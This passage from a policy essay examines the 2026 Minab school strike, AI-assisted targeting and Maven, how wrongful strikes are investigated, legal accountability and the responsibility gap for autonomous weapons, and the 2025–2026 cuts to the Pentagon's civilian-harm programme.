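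Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the question of whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures. This is plausible, since one bad entry probably gets less attention in a list of a thousand than in a list of fifty. But a staff working entirely by hand could have taken the same coordinates from the same database. On present evidence, old data and poor review caused the strike, and AI may have made the error harder to catch.

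### Control at each stage

Trump ordered the campaign, and nothing suggests that software launched a strike without an order. It is much less clear who held authority over individual targets. Cooper cannot have considered a thousand targets in a day, so either subordinates must have approved most of them or he must have approved them in batches. No public document identifies the person who approved the coordinates in Minab or shows whether that person saw more than a line on a list.

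Human control clearly failed in target checking. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That is hard to dispute for a fixed building hit on the first day, because the attackers chose the date and so had more time to look at new images of their opening targets than of any they found later.

Lack of time for review is a less convincing explanation. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check targets, which may well be true of launchers found during the fighting. But the file on the school had been wrong for about ten years, and the analyst's note was more than six years old. An officer who reviewed the file for an hour instead of a minute would still have approved the strike unless they used the extra time to check a recent photograph or call the analysts.

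Limits on weapons would not have saved the school either, because by all accounts the Tomahawks hit the place CENTCOM had sent them to. Such limits might matter for the low-cost one-way attack drones called LUCAS, which Naval Today's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports CENTCOM used in combat for the first time during the campaign. If the drones only flew to fixed coordinates, they would not count as autonomous weapons even when jammed. There is no public account of whether any of them could choose a target.

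The argument in Global Security Review that human judgement stayed central correctly describes who was responsible, and RUSI agrees that people must answer for Minab. But the article concedes that reviewers may increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it", which is close to RUSI's worry that technology will drive human decisions instead of supporting them. Neither source has data on how often that happened in Iran.

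The lack of other confirmed mistakes is weak evidence that there were none, because there appears to have been little investigation. Cooper told senators in May that there was one active civilian casualty investigation for all 13,629 munitions. By August, CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to The Intercept, whose official sources described a backlog of hundreds of Iranian cases. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is not whether a human or a machine decides but "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". With so little checking, Shabibi's finding that there is no evidence Maven made targeting more accurate does not prove that it made targeting worse.

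### Records that would settle the disagreement

Most of the missing facts should exist in files that the Pentagon already holds.

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The school's target folder, with the date of every image and the name of everyone who revalidated it | Whether anyone looked at new evidence after 2019 |
| The distribution and access log for the analyst's note | Whether officers ignored the warning or never received it |
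| Maven's log for the site, with any model outputs | Whether software proposed or ranked the school, or only passed on old coordinates |
| The approval record, including the civilian-harm estimate and legal advice | Who ordered the strike, what they saw and how long they took |
| A list of all targets by the date staff first nominated them | How many were prepared before the war |
| The number of AI proposals that people rejected, with reasons | Whether review changed what the force attacked |

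For the Minab strike, Maven's log matters most to the argument about AI. If the log contains only the old coordinates, the software can be faulted for little beyond failing to flag their age. The claim that human judgement stayed central would be hard to defend for that strike if the log shows a new recommendation that an officer accepted without opening an image. The last two rows matter more for the campaign as a whole, and the Pentagon could publish them as totals without revealing any targets.

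## Investigating a strike and assigning responsibility

The records that would settle the Minab case are much the same as those investigators need after any suspected wrongful strike. They can only use what the force kept, and someone must have the job of asking for it. American forces follow a 2023 policy, Instruction 3000.17, which the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* describes. ("Department of War" is the Pentagon's second official name.)

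### From damage assessment to correction

Suspicion that a strike harmed civilians may start with a report from an aircrew, journalist, charity or relative, or with the force's own damage assessment, if a later image shows a clinic where the launcher should be. In an initial review, staff look for American operations near the reported place and time. If they find none, they may recommend closing the case. Otherwise they begin a civilian harm assessment, in which people not directly involved in the strike decide whether it "more likely than not" harmed civilians and try to identify the causes. A commander can also order a formal investigation, for instance into possible misconduct.

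The initial review could easily miss a strike by a weapon that searches for its own targets. If jamming cut its link to headquarters, headquarters may have no record of an attack at the place where a family reports a death. Staff should log the weapon's whole search area and time window as one operation, so that a report from anywhere within that area and time matches the record.

The table goes through a full inquiry. The records are suggestions for AI-enabled strikes, not a list from the policy.

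| Step | What it should establish | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Damage assessment | What the weapon hit | Time and position of impact, the weapon's last image, later images of the site |
| Civilian-harm report | Whether the strike killed or injured civilians | Witness accounts, hospital and burial records, all operations and search areas nearby |
| Command inquiry | Who decided what, and why | Orders, target folder, that day's no-strike list, harm estimate, legal advice, time of each approval and the reasons given |
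| Technical inquiry | Why the software gave the answer it did | Software version, target library, settings, raw sensor data, confidence scores, state of the radio link, a recording of the operator's screen |
| Findings | The causes, with the evidence for each | All of the above, and a list of what investigators could not obtain |
| Discipline or prosecution | Whether a person broke a duty, and in what state of mind | Training records, warnings sent to that person, proof that they opened them |
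| Payment to victims | Who suffered what loss | Names, injuries, damage, and the reasons for any refusal to pay |
| Correction | Whether the fix works | The change made, new test results, every unit still using the old version |

The Pentagon's description includes no separate technical inquiry. Deveraux, who wants technical experts on the investigating team, quotes Robert Work's list of possible causes, which ranges from faulty design and inadequate testing to poor training, bad intelligence and enemy action. To tell these apart, engineers need an exact copy of the software that ran that day, because testing an updated version proves very little. They can feed the copy the same sensor data and see whether it makes the same mistake. If it does, the fault probably lies in the model or its target library; otherwise, they should look at the sensor, the settings or possible jamming. For a language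 model, they also need the full prompt and the sampling settings, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

Investigators also have to reconstruct what the officer saw, which may differ from what the database held. Memory is a poor guide to this. For example, the crew of the Vincennes remembered the aircraft descending, but the ship's data tapes showed it climbing.

The inquiry's two purposes conflict, because engineers want witnesses to admit mistakes and prosecutors may want to use those admissions. American military aviation therefore runs separate investigations after a crash. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a different team gathers evidence for legal purposes. Deveraux's mishap database would need the same separation, because otherwise operators would have good reason to report as little as possible.

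### Who can answer in law

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building the Taliban had seized. Their targeting system had first directed them to an empty field, and a data link had failed. The military disciplined sixteen people with measures such as reprimands, but nobody faced a court-martial. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the label "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

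That is roughly how the law works, though the required state of mind depends on who is answering and under which rules.

| Who | Route | State of mind required | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Committing a war crime in person | Usually intent and knowledge | The operator believed the target was military |
| Commander who ordered the strike | Ordering the crime, or launching an attack known to be disproportionate | Intent, or knowledge that civilian harm would be clearly excessive | The software's estimate was low and the commander believed it |
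| Superior | Failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes | Knew, or should have known, of the crimes | A subordinate must have committed a crime |
| State | Breach of the law of war by its forces | None in general, though some duties depend on what its forces could reasonably know | Few courts can hear the claim |
| Maker | Defective product or failure to warn; in rare cases, assisting a crime | Often negligence or none for a civil claim; at least knowledge for a crime | Legal protection for military contractors |

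The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which the United States has not joined, requires intent and knowledge for most war crimes. An officer who honestly believes that a radar belongs to the air defences does not intend to attack a civilian object, even if the belief is careless. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" for its most serious violations. The Red Cross's commentary interprets this word to include recklessness (seeing a risk and accepting it) but not ordinary negligence. The UN mission described the Minab failure as "beyond mere negligence", which places it closer to recklessness under that interpretation.

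National military law also punishes negligence that does not amount to a war crime. An American officer can face trial for negligent dereliction of duty, or for involuntary manslaughter if the officer's culpable negligence kills someone. These charges fit most targeting mistakes better than war crimes charges do. Commanders decide whether to bring them or issue a reprimand, and a reprimand leaves the public with little to examine.

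The Cove cites Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I as the legal basis for its proposed records. Those articles make commanders responsible for preventing and reporting violations by people under them. A superior who ignores reports that crews are deliberately bombing clinics can be guilty without having ordered the attacks. But a missile is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If everyone below the superior made an honest mistake, the superior cannot be found guilty on this basis, however many mistakes there were.

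Manufacturers are even harder to hold liable, at least in American courts. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that helped build Aegis, the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. Contractors also have a defence when the government approved precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

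### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think autonomous weapons create a problem that better statutes can't solve. Andreas Matthias set out the general form of the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. With an ordinary machine, the maker answers for defects and the user for misuse. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, following rules that nobody wrote. Neither the maker nor the user can then predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to be blamed.

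Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state fights justly only if somebody can justly answer for the people it kills.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses targets for reasons that its designers and its commander neither set nor could foresee.
3. The designers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the weapon might choose wrongly.
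4. The commander is not to blame for a choice that the orders did not determine.
5. The weapon cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
6. So nobody can answer for the deaths, and using the weapon is wrong.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Sparrow was writing about machines far more independent than a missile that compares radar pulses with a stored library. Such a missile does not learn in flight, and testers can measure its error rate even though they can't predict which targets it will misidentify. A commander who launches one knowing that about one search in ten ends in a misidentification has chosen to accept that risk. However, Matthias's point still partly applies to image classifiers, because nobody wrote the rule they use to recognise a launcher.

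Commanders are usually said to be responsible for deciding to use the weapon, in line with the accountability principle that governments endorsed in Geneva in 2019. This works well when a commander chose a bad area or ignored a known fault, but not when the launch was reasonable. If the tests were good and the staff had checked the area, the principle still requires a human to be accountable but doesn't show that the commander did anything wrong, so punishing the commander would mean using them as a scapegoat.

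Major Jason DiNapoli, an American military lawyer, writes in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that placing a human "in the loop" offers some reassurance that humans are accountable, but sets no threshold for how much that human must contribute. A force could therefore put a junior officer at the end of the process to take the blame for errors the officer had no means of catching.

Recklessness covers some of the remaining cases. A commander who launches a weapon while aware that nobody has tested it near civilian radars has accepted a serious risk, even without knowing exactly how it will go wrong. But prosecutors have to prove that awareness, and official approval can lead a commander to sincerely trust a bad system. The ICC's judges have also read its general rule as excluding recklessness. Commanders also have an incentive not to read the test report, since those who read it are easier to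 convict. Forces could reduce this incentive by requiring commanders to sign for the known error rates before they may launch.

A state can be held responsible for a strike even if no individual is found guilty. In 1996, eight years after the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, but it did not accept legal liability. Iran could bring the case only because a treaty gave the court jurisdiction. State responsibility also requires a breach, so a state may owe no compensation for a reasonable mistake made after taking every feasible precaution. Compensation paid by the state also does little to change how individual officers behave.

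The responsibility gap is real but smaller than Sparrow thought, and it isn't unique to AI. An ordinary bomb with a hidden fault can also kill people without anyone being to blame. Governments should worry that they could widen the gap by buying software they can't inspect and by dividing decisions so finely that each person involved acts reasonably.

### A civilian radar inside the approved area

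Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to search 100 square kilometres for one type of air-defence radar. The weapon has passed its reviews, and it stays within its area and time limit. It misclassifies a weather radar as the target and destroys it, killing two technicians. Investigators can't determine the commander's criminal liability from the wreckage alone.

| What investigators find | Likely criminal liability | Who else may answer |
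|---|---|---|
| The weather service had installed the radar the day before, and no map, list or recent image showed it | None | The state may pay voluntarily |
| A public website gave the radar's position, and nobody looked | Possibly negligent dereliction; probably no war crime | The state, for failing to take feasible precautions |
| The commander knew the radar was there and had read that the weapon attacked that model in one test in five | Possibly manslaughter; a war crime on the reading that includes recklessness | The state |
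| The commander wanted the weather radar gone and drew the search area around it | A war crime | The state |
| The supplier had changed the target library after approval without telling anyone | None for the unit | The supplier, under its contract |
| It was the third such strike that month, and a superior had read both earlier reports but kept authorising launches | Possibly recklessness by the superior | The state |

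A court might disagree with any of these interpretations. In the row about the test report, an ICC prosecutor would struggle because knowing of a one-in-five chance is far from knowing that the attack will happen. In the supplier's case, the failure to warn should defeat the contractor's usual defence, but the families could still lose in an American court because the deaths arose from combat. The superior in the last row escapes command responsibility because no subordinate committed a crime, so prosecutors would have to rely on the superior's own decision to keep using the weapon.

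If the enemy had secretly been using the weather radar to track aircraft, the radar was a military objective, though neither the weapon nor the commander could have detected this. The target would have been lawful only by chance, and investigators should still treat the misidentification as a failure that needs correcting.

If the weapon destroyed itself on impact and nobody stored its settings, investigators may not be able to tell which row applies. In practice, the case would probably end as in the first row, with nobody liable.

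### Logs, databases and unit procedures

Mandatory logs are therefore the most useful of the current proposals. The Senate committee's bill would require records of the data and logic behind target selection. Deveraux doubts that modern machine learning can always provide explanations, and suggests that policy may have to rely more on audits after the event and heavier reporting when forces use autonomous weapons. But a log can be valuable without explaining the model, because the version, settings and sensor data would let engineers repeat the error. A force can save the version and settings before launch, when jamming doesn't matter. If a unit loses the data recorded in flight, a sensible rule would require it to send another sensor to see what the weapon hit before launching again in a similar area.

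Incident databases can mislead unless they also record strikes that went well. Suppose 200 weapons each hit something, ten of them hit the wrong thing, and the force observes 40 per cent of the impacts. It will probably learn of about four errors. Dividing four by 200 gives an error rate of 2 per cent, but the true rate is 5 per cent. Dividing four by the 80 observed impacts gives the true rate if those impacts are typical, but they may not be, since forces tend to watch the places they consider important.

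The Cove proposes several procedures that a unit could try without waiting for new doctrine. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and a warning about the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item by name. This takes a few seconds. A recording of it would be good evidence of what the commander knew but weak evidence of judgement, because people can recite a checklist without thinking. Another procedure requires a second person to authorise the strike when the risk to civilians exceeds a set level. As with any second check, that person should see different evidence.

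Its proposal for reviews after AI-derived strikes is the strongest. Each unit would record the model, the confidence score, the evidence used for verification and any doubts about the training data, and pass these on to a higher formation. If units did this after every such strike, not only the bad ones, they would supply the totals that an incident database needs.

### American civilian-harm policy in 2026

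The Pentagon nearly had part of such a database. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions, included a data platform for standardised incident reports, due to start work on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped funding the platform. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and cut key staff.

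The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that seven of the 11 objectives were mostly complete by February 2025. Two senior officials then proposed eliminating or shrinking parts of the programme. The defense secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but many offices had stopped work anyway. The department fully met none of the objectives on time. The inspector also found that regional commands needed common standards for positive identification and training against cognitive bias, both of which matter more once software proposes the targets.

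The DoD Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* describes this as a finding that the Pentagon is breaking the law. That goes further than the inspector's words, though the facts point in that direction. The missing platform was meant to serve three of the nine purposes Congress set for the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The centre had also lost many of its staff and leaders by September 2025, according to the inspector. The inspector asked for a plan to comply with the law, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that one was needed.

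Senior commanders had advised against the cuts. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, describe an early 2025 poll that gave them three options: cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington or abolishing the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65 per cent cut as the least damaging, and two rejected all three options. Central Command wanted to keep its full staff of 16 and warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". By late August 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026).

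The annual casualty report, a product of the remaining system, attributes 153 deaths and 243 injuries in 2025 to three air strikes in Yemen, compared with two deaths and two injuries for 2024 (Singh and Ali, 2026). For the strike near Saada on 28 April, the table gives 68 killed and 47 injured, while the text gives 47 killed and 68 injured. The totals match the table. If the text is right, the three strikes killed 132 people and injured 264. This is an easy error to make, but someone should have caught it, because the report's main purpose is to count deaths.

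Investigators made no site visits and interviewed no witnesses for any of the three strikes, because the areas were contested. Each time, the department decided that a condolence payment was "not appropriate" and gave no reason. Such payments are voluntary and are not an admission of wrongdoing. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the retreat from earlier policy has left victims without access to amends. The entries omit what software the planners used and who approved the strikes, so they are no help in judging whether AI contributed.

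The count is also incomplete. Another 15 incidents in Yemen were still under assessment in February 2026. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the count excludes everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) says that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims from that year.

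Investigators can reopen old cases. After civil society groups supplied new information, Africa Command used new methods to re-examine footage of a 2018 strike in Somalia, and in 2025 it acknowledged the death of a teenage boy. The review was possible because the command still had the footage and had staff with time to watch it.

According to Turse, the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up work on civilian harm. Using software to sort a backlog of reports is reasonable, but an assistant that draws on the same database as the targeting staff could repeat the mistake that caused the strike and label a school as a naval building. Investigators should look at images with known dates and outside testimony before they read the assistant's summary.
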